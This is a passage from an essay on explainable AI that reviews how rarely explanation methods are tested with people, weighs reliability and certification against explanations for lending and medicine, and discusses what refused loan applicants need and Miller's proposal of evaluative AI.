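Most researchers don't test new explanation methods on people, even though the results of such tests have been mixed. Suh and colleagues (2025) searched more than 18,000 papers that used words related to explainability or interpretability, and put their main finding in the title, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*.

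The 2026 *Position* by Moshkovitz and colleagues gives a higher figure for a narrower group. They used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 11% included user studies, 77% proposed a new method, and 56% claimed to test faithfulness. They checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so the 11% could be off by several points, but only a very large error would make user studies common.

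The two percentages differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Suh and colleagues searched much more widely, and many of the papers they found may never have claimed to help anybody. A physicist who uses SHAP to study a model of galaxies, for example, has little reason to test the explanations on volunteers. Human studies are also more common at conferences on human-computer interaction, which Moshkovitz and colleagues left out. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, searched databases that cover such fields and found 100 articles with user studies. So the evidence exists, but many of the people who invent explanation methods don't produce it, and they publish in different places from the people who do.

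Practitioners are more satisfied than the experiments would suggest. Among 34 people with direct experience of explanation methods in a survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1% said the methods had helped significantly and 32.4% said moderately. But 44.1% had difficulty explaining results to end users, and the same share did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Only 11.8% had run a user study. People who like explanation tools may have been more willing to answer the survey.

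When researchers build explanations for users, they often choose an easy form. Afroogh and colleagues describe Hoffman's review of 34 systems published between 2019 and 2021. Most offered shallow explanations, such as which features had mattered. Hoffman thought systems helped people make sense of an AI more when people could explore and question them, but these systems were the least common.

### Reliable systems instead of explanations

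If explanations do little for users, perhaps users should instead ask for good evidence that the system works. Several philosophers argue that such evidence can justify relying on a system that nobody can explain.

Durán and Formanek (2018) developed this idea for computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust*. A large simulation can have too many steps for any scientist to follow. They argue that scientists can still be justified in believing the results if they come from a reliable process, meaning one that gives the right result most of the time. Evidence of reliability includes tests against known results, checks that small changes in the assumptions do not overturn the outcome, the track record of similar methods, and expert judgement. A bank could collect the same kinds of evidence about its network without finding the unit that subtracts 15 points.

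In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) notes that doctors rightly prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. London adds that medicine has often gone wrong by trusting a plausible account of how a treatment should work without testing whether it did. A hospital would repeat this mistake if it preferred a less accurate system because its explanations sounded sensible.

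Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that people usually want to understand a model for some further purpose, such as avoiding discrimination or justifying reliance on an output, and that there may be better ways to achieve it. Slack and colleagues' disguised classifiers support her argument, since a simple count of decisions would have exposed the bias that LIME and SHAP missed.

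*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects similar arguments from medicine. One is that clinicians do not need a detailed explanation of every recommendation if they are satisfied that the system is accurate and reliable. Another is that patients will trust technology that their doctors recommend. Critics reply that trust in a doctor does not transfer so easily to the technology.

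Afroogh and colleagues propose a programme based on this position. They distinguish trust, a feeling of confidence in a system, from reliance, which is based on verified, consistent performance. In their certification scheme, qualified experts would test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. They still want technical research into how models work internally, but they oppose presenting its results to users as explanations of the world.

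The experiment with 457 clinicians is good evidence for this programme. Each clinician saw only a few patients, with coloured patches on the X-rays, and most could not make up for the model's bias. It makes little sense to ask every doctor to find the same fault separately. Someone who tested the model on thousands of patients and compared its errors by age would have had a much better chance of finding the bias, and could have stopped the hospital from using the model.

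Certification works less well for loans than for drugs. When a trial gives half its patients a placebo, doctors learn what happens without treatment, but a bank that refuses an applicant doesn't learn whether she would have repaid. A network could therefore have an excellent record of repayment and still reject many reliable borrowers. To detect this, the bank would have to deliberately lend to some people whom the network would refuse. Conditions may also change after certification, for example if a recession makes short credit histories more or less important.

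### What a refused applicant can do with reliability

Suppose experts nevertheless certify that the bank's network makes the right decision for 95% of applicants. Out of 10,000 applicants, 500 receive a wrong decision, and the certificate does not identify them. The certificate gives the bank good reason to use the network. A refused applicant can infer from it that her refusal was probably right, but it is little help if she wants to show that it was wrong.

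The applicant's problem may also be something the experts never certified, such as a typing error in her file, which she can discover only if somebody tells her which figures the bank used. That is why laws that let people contest decisions require reasons as well as accuracy. London's comparison with medicine doesn't hold here, because a patient and the doctor who prescribes her aspirin want the same thing, while the applicant and the bank may be opponents.

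The experiments provide little evidence about people in her position, because participants in most of them decided about somebody or something else and were scored on how often they were right. To test explanations for applicants, researchers could give people refusals based on files with planted errors, explain the refusal to half of them, and count how many in each group found the error. Until someone runs such tests on a large scale, the disappointing results with doctors and online workers are a poor reason to stop giving applicants explanations.

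Applicants, however, need true statements that they can check against what they know, such as the debt on file, the threshold for approval and a counterfactual that an analyst has tested on the network. They do not need explanations that make them trust the bank, and a persuasive one could discourage a justified complaint. Certification is compatible with giving applicants true statements, because a bank could have experts test its network as a whole and still tell each applicant which facts counted against her.

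### Evidence for and against

Loan officers and doctors have a different problem, since they make decisions with an AI system's advice. Most systems recommend an answer and then justify it, so the user can accept or reject the recommendation but has little reason to consider anything else. Tim Miller, who complained in 2017 that researchers were building explanations for themselves, proposed an alternative called evaluative AI in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). People would choose which options to consider, and the system would give them evidence for and against each one instead of making a recommendation.

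A loan officer might ask the system about approving the full loan and about approving a smaller one. The system could reply that the applicant's heavy debt counts against the full loan, that her steady income counts in its favour, and that borrowers with similar debts have mostly repaid smaller loans. The officer would have to weigh these points because the system would not provide a score of 30 to agree with.

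Some of the earlier experiments support parts of this proposal. The readable formula did no harm when people estimated an apartment's price before seeing the model, perhaps because they had already noticed the bathrooms. When the AI's confidence was low, Bansal and colleagues gave people reasons for its second choice as well as its first. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as the researchers had hoped. But their final accuracy did not improve significantly, possibly because they doubted the AI's answer without knowing which answer was right.

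The AI still displayed its preferred answer, so this was not a full test of Miller's idea. But the result suggests that arguments on both sides are not enough if the user cannot judge them. Evaluative AI also takes more of the user's time, and a bank that bought a network to avoid paying officers to study each file may not want it. Where an AI system is much more accurate than its users, hiding its recommendation could make decisions worse.

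Evidence for refusing a loan would have to be true of borrowers as well as of the model. A list of reasons for refusal would be misleading if it included a suppressor variable, which a network uses only to correct another figure. Someone who knows why people miss repayments would need to decide which items belong on the list.
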